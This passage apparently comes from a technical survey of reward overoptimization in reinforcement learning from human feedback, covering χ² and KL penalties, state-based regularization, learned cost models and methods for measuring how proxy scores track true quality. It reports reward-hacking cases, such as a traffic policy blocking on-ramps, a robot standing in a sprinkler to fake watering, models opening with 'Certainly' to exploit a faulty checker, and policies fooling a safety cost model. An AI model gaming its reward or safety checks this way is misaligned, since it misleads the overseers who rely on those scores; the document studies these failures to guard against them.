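Here χ² is the average of (probability ratio − 1)² under the base policy. The proxy's gain counts only by the amount it exceeds a term that grows with distance and shrinks as the correlation improves. In the example, the bound guarantees a true reward of at least 0.13 under the constant penalty and at least −0.08 under the weakening rule, both close to the actual rewards.

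The theorem suggests penalizing $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with a coefficient of $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This penalty limits the pursuit of extreme scores more than a KL penalty does, but setting its coefficient correctly requires an accurate estimate of the correlation $\rho$. A sample of 50 outputs from the reference policy would miss the 1% exploit about 60% of the time. The estimated correlation would then be perfect, and the coefficient would be zero.

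### Counting where the policy ends up

The theorem applies to the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. An ordinary KL penalty compares only the actions in each state, but over a long task small changes in action can add up to large changes in the states reached.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated diabetes patient. The true reward reflects the patient's health, but the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Suppose each dose varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the new policy lowers the average dose by 0.1. The KL divergence per dose is only 0.005. After 1,000 doses, the total is 100 units lower on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The KL divergence between the two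 distributions of totals is 5, a thousand times the figure for one dose.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare visited states by training a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the base policy's, then using its output to estimate the probability ratio. They tested the approach in five environments. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the unconstrained policy learned to block highway on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In a small grid world, a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato plant look watered. In another, they trained a language model against a small reward model, with a larger one as the true reward.

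The table shows the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
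| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the base policy. Penalties on actions alone barely changed the pandemic and glucose results, while a χ² penalty on both states and actions brought the glucose policy close to −43.4, the score from training on the true reward. Most of that improvement came from including states, since a KL penalty on states and actions reached −48.9. The choice of χ² mattered more in the grid world, where the same KL penalty reached only 6.86. For the language model, χ² scored 0.13 higher than KL, which is less than the variation between KL runs.

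The last two methods are the same for a language model that answers one prompt at a time, because the whole response counts as a single action and the policy does not affect the prompt. They can differ for an agent that holds a conversation or uses tools, because each action affects what the agent sees next.

### When the cost is also a proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues remark that constrained reinforcement learning just moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints. Safe RLHF uses a learned cost model, which correctly classified 95.62% of test responses as safe or harmful in the first round but only about 85% in the next two.

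Pandit and colleagues found that this cost model reacted to words more than to meaning. For example, it rated as unsafe a harmless refusal to explain lock picking. It marked only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF policy as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. Pandit and colleagues trace part of the problem to learning from comparisons. When annotators compare two safe responses, training pushes up the cost of the less safe one, sometimes past zero. Their own cost model, trained on absolute labels, matched the experts' judgments much more closely, but about 9% of the responses it marked as safe were unsafe.

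A cost model's dangerous errors are the harmful responses it misses, because the constraint steers the policy toward them. Suppose the harmful output in the three-output example comes in two equally common versions, and the cost model detects only one. The multiplier holds the detected version at 2%, so the measured cost always meets the limit. But the two versions together make up 5% of outputs at β = 1, 17% at β = 0.5, and more than 70% at β = 0.25.

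A held-out safety test wouldn't reveal this if it used the same cost model, as the test by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues does. Its guarantee covers the model's scores, so a policy that had learned to fool the model would pass with high confidence. People could label the held-out responses instead, which would take a few thousand judgments per test. The guarantee would then cover human judgments of harm, but the test could still miss harms too rare to appear in the sample.

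## How can one find out which rule a given proxy calls for?

About a thousand human judgments, spread across the range of proxy scores, can show which rule suits a proxy. Their purpose is to measure $h(s)$, the average true reward of outputs with proxy score $s$.

This curve is enough to choose between rules that depend only on the score. Such a rule leaves the relative odds of equal-scoring outputs unchanged, so the policy's average true reward is the average of $h$ over the scores it produces. By the equal-budget argument, the best score-based policy for a given KL divergence is the one a constant penalty produces when $h(s)$ replaces the proxy reward.

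If $h$ rises in a straight line, it is the proxy on a different scale, and a constant β needs no correction. If $h$ gets steeper toward the top, the ideal reward spreads the highest scores further apart, as a weakening rule does. If $h$ keeps rising but more slowly, a tightening rule fits better. If $h$ goes flat, the developer should cap the reward where it flattens. If $h$ falls, the policy should stay below the score where the fall begins. This last limit applies to each output, unlike the thresholds that Moskovitz and colleagues set on the average score.

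### A worked example

Suppose a proxy sorts outputs into five bins, scored 0 to 4, and people judge whether each sampled output is acceptable. The table gives the percentage acceptable for four imaginary proxies.

| Proxy score | Share of reference outputs | Steepens | Rises steadily | Flattens | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 40% | 35 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 9% | 45 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
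| 3 | 0.9% | 65 | 75 | 61 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 95 | 90 | 59 | 20 |

The next table shows the percentage of acceptable outputs after training to the optimum, with every rule at a KL divergence of 1. The weakening rule suits the first proxy best. Its β falls from about 1.8 at the bottom of the scale to 0.5 at the top.

| Rule | Steepens | Rises steadily | Flattens | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening | **49.0** | 54.8 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
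| Constant β | 47.1 | **56.7** | 52.2 | 47.6 |
| Reward capped at 2 | 42.6 | 54.9 | **53.9** | 53.0 |
| No outputs above 2 | 40.9 | 53.4 | 53.4 | **53.4** |

Each proxy has a different best rule. The wrong choice does the most harm with the falling proxy, where the weakening rule barely improves on the reference policy's 39%. The constant penalty also falls short there, even with early stopping. Its percentage peaks at about 48% near this divergence and drops to 46% at a divergence of 2, where the policy that avoids scores above 2 reaches 59%.

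Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, give a formula that locates such a peak. If $D$ is the KL divergence, the average true reward under a constant penalty changes at the rate

$$\frac{dE_\pi[\text{true reward}]}{dD} = \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(h(s),\,s)}{\mathrm{Var}_\pi(s)}$$

The fraction is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the curve, with each score weighted by how often the current policy produces it. A drop in the curve at the highest scores barely affects the slope while the policy rarely scores that high. As high scores become common, the drop lowers the slope, and the true reward peaks when the slope reaches zero.

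### Collecting the labels

With 200 yes-or-no labels in a bin, the estimated share of acceptable outputs has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points when half the outputs are acceptable. The difference between two such bins has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 15-point steps of the steadily rising proxy would be easy to detect, but the values 60, 61 and 59 could reflect a flat, slightly rising or slightly falling trend.

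Five bins of 200 outputs need only 1,000 labels, but finding 200 outputs from the top 0.1% takes about 200,000 draws. The proxy has to score every draw, though people only have to read the outputs they label. If a developer labeled 1,000 outputs at random, about one would come from the top bin. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes the same problem in sorting documents, where estimates of a proxy's error rate become unreliable in score ranges with few labels.

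Pooling outputs from different prompts can also distort the curve. If easy prompts get both higher scores and better answers, the pooled curve will rise even if scores are unrelated to answer quality within each prompt. Ranking outputs within each prompt avoids this. For example, a developer could draw 1,000 answers to each of 200 prompts, then label the top-scoring answer to each and some lower-ranked ones.

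Fitting a smooth curve uses the labels more efficiently than averaging them in separate bins. Choi and colleagues tested several ways to predict how much human ratings would improve from giving more weight to outputs with higher proxy scores. On a set of rated summaries, the average error was 0.030 with binned averages, 0.013 with a spline (a smooth curve) and 0.012 with isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never goes down. Isotonic regression is unsuitable for this question, however, because it assumes that human ratings never fall as the proxy score rises.

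Choi and colleagues checked their predictions mainly up to a KL divergence of 0.10, and in two of their four settings up to 0.20. Even best-of-2 sampling reaches about 0.19, so their results provide little evidence about strong optimization, where the choice of rule matters most. They also trained a small model with DPO and scored it with a separate reward model. Its score gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have produced at the same divergence.

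### Why one measurement isn't enough

The curve describes the reference policy's outputs, but training changes how often the model produces each output. Even under a score-based rule, a network may learn exploits much faster than good answers with the same score, as when models learned to open with "Certainly" because a faulty checker rewarded it. Suppose 90% of top-scoring outputs are acceptable at first and 1% use one exploit. If training raises the exploit's share to 50%, only about 45% of top-scoring outputs will be acceptable, although no output's score has changed.

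Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a test for such changes. They fit the relationship between a cheap judge's scores and a trusted judge's scores on one policy's responses, then collect a few trusted scores for each new policy and check whether the average prediction error is still zero. When they tried this with policies answering the same 4,961 prompts, the fitted relationship held for three new policies but overestimated the trusted scores of a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on average. These policies differed only in model or system prompt. A policy trained against the cheap judge might break the relationship more subtly, for instance by earning less than predicted at high scores and more at low ones. Those errors could cancel in the average, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking each tenth of the score range separately when more precision is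 needed.

Later measurements need fewer draws because training makes high scores more common. In the example, the constant penalty raises the top bin's share from 0.1% to 7.6%, so collecting 200 examples from that bin takes about 2,600 draws instead of 200,000. The new labels describe the current policy, which is what the developer needs to decide whether to continue.

### Harms that the average hides

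Even an accurate average may not reveal rare, severe failures. If one top-scoring output in 1,000 is an exploit, a random sample of 200 will contain no exploits 82% of the time. If the sample does contain one, a yes-or-no judgment would mark it unacceptable, the same as a dull summary, even if it did a thousand times as much harm.

If none of 200 labeled outputs is an exploit, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that exploits make up less than about 1.5% of the bin. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 labels. For harms rarer than that, a developer needs protection that doesn't depend on seeing them first, such as a limit on how much more likely any output can become. Testing the tails of reward-model scores, as Kwa and colleagues did, doesn't rule out such harms, because an extremely bad output can have only a moderately high score.

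### What calibration studies have measured

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that outputs scoring 0.7 succeed 70% of the time. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, study this for reward models that estimate whether a coding agent has fixed a software problem. They define the bias at score $s$ as

$$b(s) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = s) - s$$

which is the height of the curve $h$ above or below the score itself. If outputs scoring 0.9 are correct 60% of the time, the bias is −0.3.

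Shum and colleagues found two reward models that looked about equally good at picking the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning improved steadily with the first and collapsed with the second. The first was about three times better calibrated, but it was also better at telling correct attempts from incorrect ones across the whole range, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

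Calibration error is also a poor guide to which rule to use, because it usually averages the size of $b(s)$ over all scores and ignores its sign and where it occurs. A reward model that overestimates every output by 0.3 has a large calibration error, but subtracting 0.3 from every reward doesn't change the best policy. A model that is accurate except in the top 0.1% of scores has almost no calibration error and may still need a cap.

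Shum and colleagues also picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 attempts, which tests the top of the scale more directly. As the number of attempts grew, reward models trained on more than 20,000 examples generally did better, while some trained on fewer than 5,000 did worse. Since more attempts mean stronger selection for high scores, this suggests that the curve rises at the top for a well-trained reward model and can fall there for a poorly trained one.

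*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibration" in a different sense. It replaces each output's score with the fraction of 100 reference responses to the same prompt that score lower. This makes scores comparable across prompts, but it preserves the proxy's order within each prompt and uses no true rewards, so it can't reveal whether the highest scores are wrong. It does cap the reward, because every output that beats all 100 responses gets a 1.

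Their results also show that the right reward shape depends on how people will use the policy. Transformations that stretched the top of the scale worked best when users would take the best of four responses. Flattening the top worked better when the model had to withstand repeated attempts to elicit a harmful answer, because the worst response then mattered most. These comparisons used a larger reward model as the judge. A developer who plans to sample several responses should therefore choose the rule by the quality of the response users finally receive.

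Process reward models score partial solutions by how likely they are to lead to a correct answer, and the scores are often too high. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores with how often language models succeeded when they finished each partial solution many times. Scores were too high most often for weaker models and harder problems. On recent AIME contests, the average calibration error for one 7-billion-parameter model was 0.51. Retraining the reward model's final layer on solutions to 500 other problems reduced it to 0.07. Methods that adjusted the score without using the problem's content usually worked less well on these contests, which suggests that applying the same correction to every problem leaves much of the error in place.

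Part of that error comes from a change of policy. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, point out that the same half-finished solution has a lower chance of success if a weaker model finishes it. A reward model trained on a strong model's attempts will overestimate the weaker model's chances, even if its estimates for the strong model were perfect. A finished answer doesn't have this problem, because its correctness no longer depends on which model continues it.

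Some developers already use a measured curve to correct the reward. *SCRIBE* (2026), which trains language models to use tools, has a judge score each subgoal from 0 to 3. It then looks up how often each score led to a completed task and adjusts the reward to match. The correction preserves the order of the scores, so it can flatten the reward at the top of the scale but can't make a higher score receive a lower reward.

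### How far the data allow the policy to move

The curve says which rule to use, but not how much KL divergence to allow. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit from the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy. If $K$ is the allowed divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of the gold reward and $p$ the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then

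$$\text{gain in gold reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term in the minimum appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit any one prompt. The policy can't do better than choose the best of those, and choosing the best of $m$ responses takes a KL divergence of at most $\log m$. The divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

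With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.1$, the upper limit is about 11, but the gain that the paper shows to be achievable depends on $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$, which is only 4.3. The theory is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the budget by 1.2 to 2.3.

These results assume that gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, and that whoever chose the comparisons didn't know the rewards. Independence is a strong assumption because it means comparing two responses gives no information about any third response. Real reward models generalize from one response to another, so they may support more movement than the formula allows.

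The theory also doesn't explain why gold reward falls. It assumes the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's gold reward given the data, so $h(s) = s$ and a constant penalty is the right rule. Gold reward then stops rising once the budget is exceeded, but it doesn't fall.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest gold reward grows with the data, using proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so both fit almost equally well. They didn't test whether the divergence at the peak grows as predicted, which a developer setting a budget would most want to know.

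### A fair comparison of the rules

A direct test would train policies against the same frozen proxy using a constant penalty, a weakening rule or a tightening rule, with everything else unchanged. Researchers would need to run each rule at several strengths so that they can plot gold reward against measured KL divergence and compare the rules at equal divergence.

The gold reward should come from people, or from a model trained on different data. Each run should continue well past its peak in gold reward. Before the peak, a rule can look better just because it lets the policy change faster, and a comparison that stops there would miss the overoptimization that the rules are supposed to prevent.

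The test also needs several runs per setting, each with a different random seed. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, the estimated difference between two rules has a standard error of 1.9 points with five runs per rule and 1 point with 18.

Researchers could test the curve itself at the same time by measuring it for two or more proxies whose curves differ in shape, then predicting the best rule for each before training. If the predictions failed, new labels for the trained policies' outputs would show whether the curve had moved.

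The experiments behind the existing rules are much narrower. Fan and colleagues compared ADRPO with fixed penalties, and Kang and colleagues compared the Adversarial KL Factor with ordinary ones. Neither group tested the opposite of its own rule.
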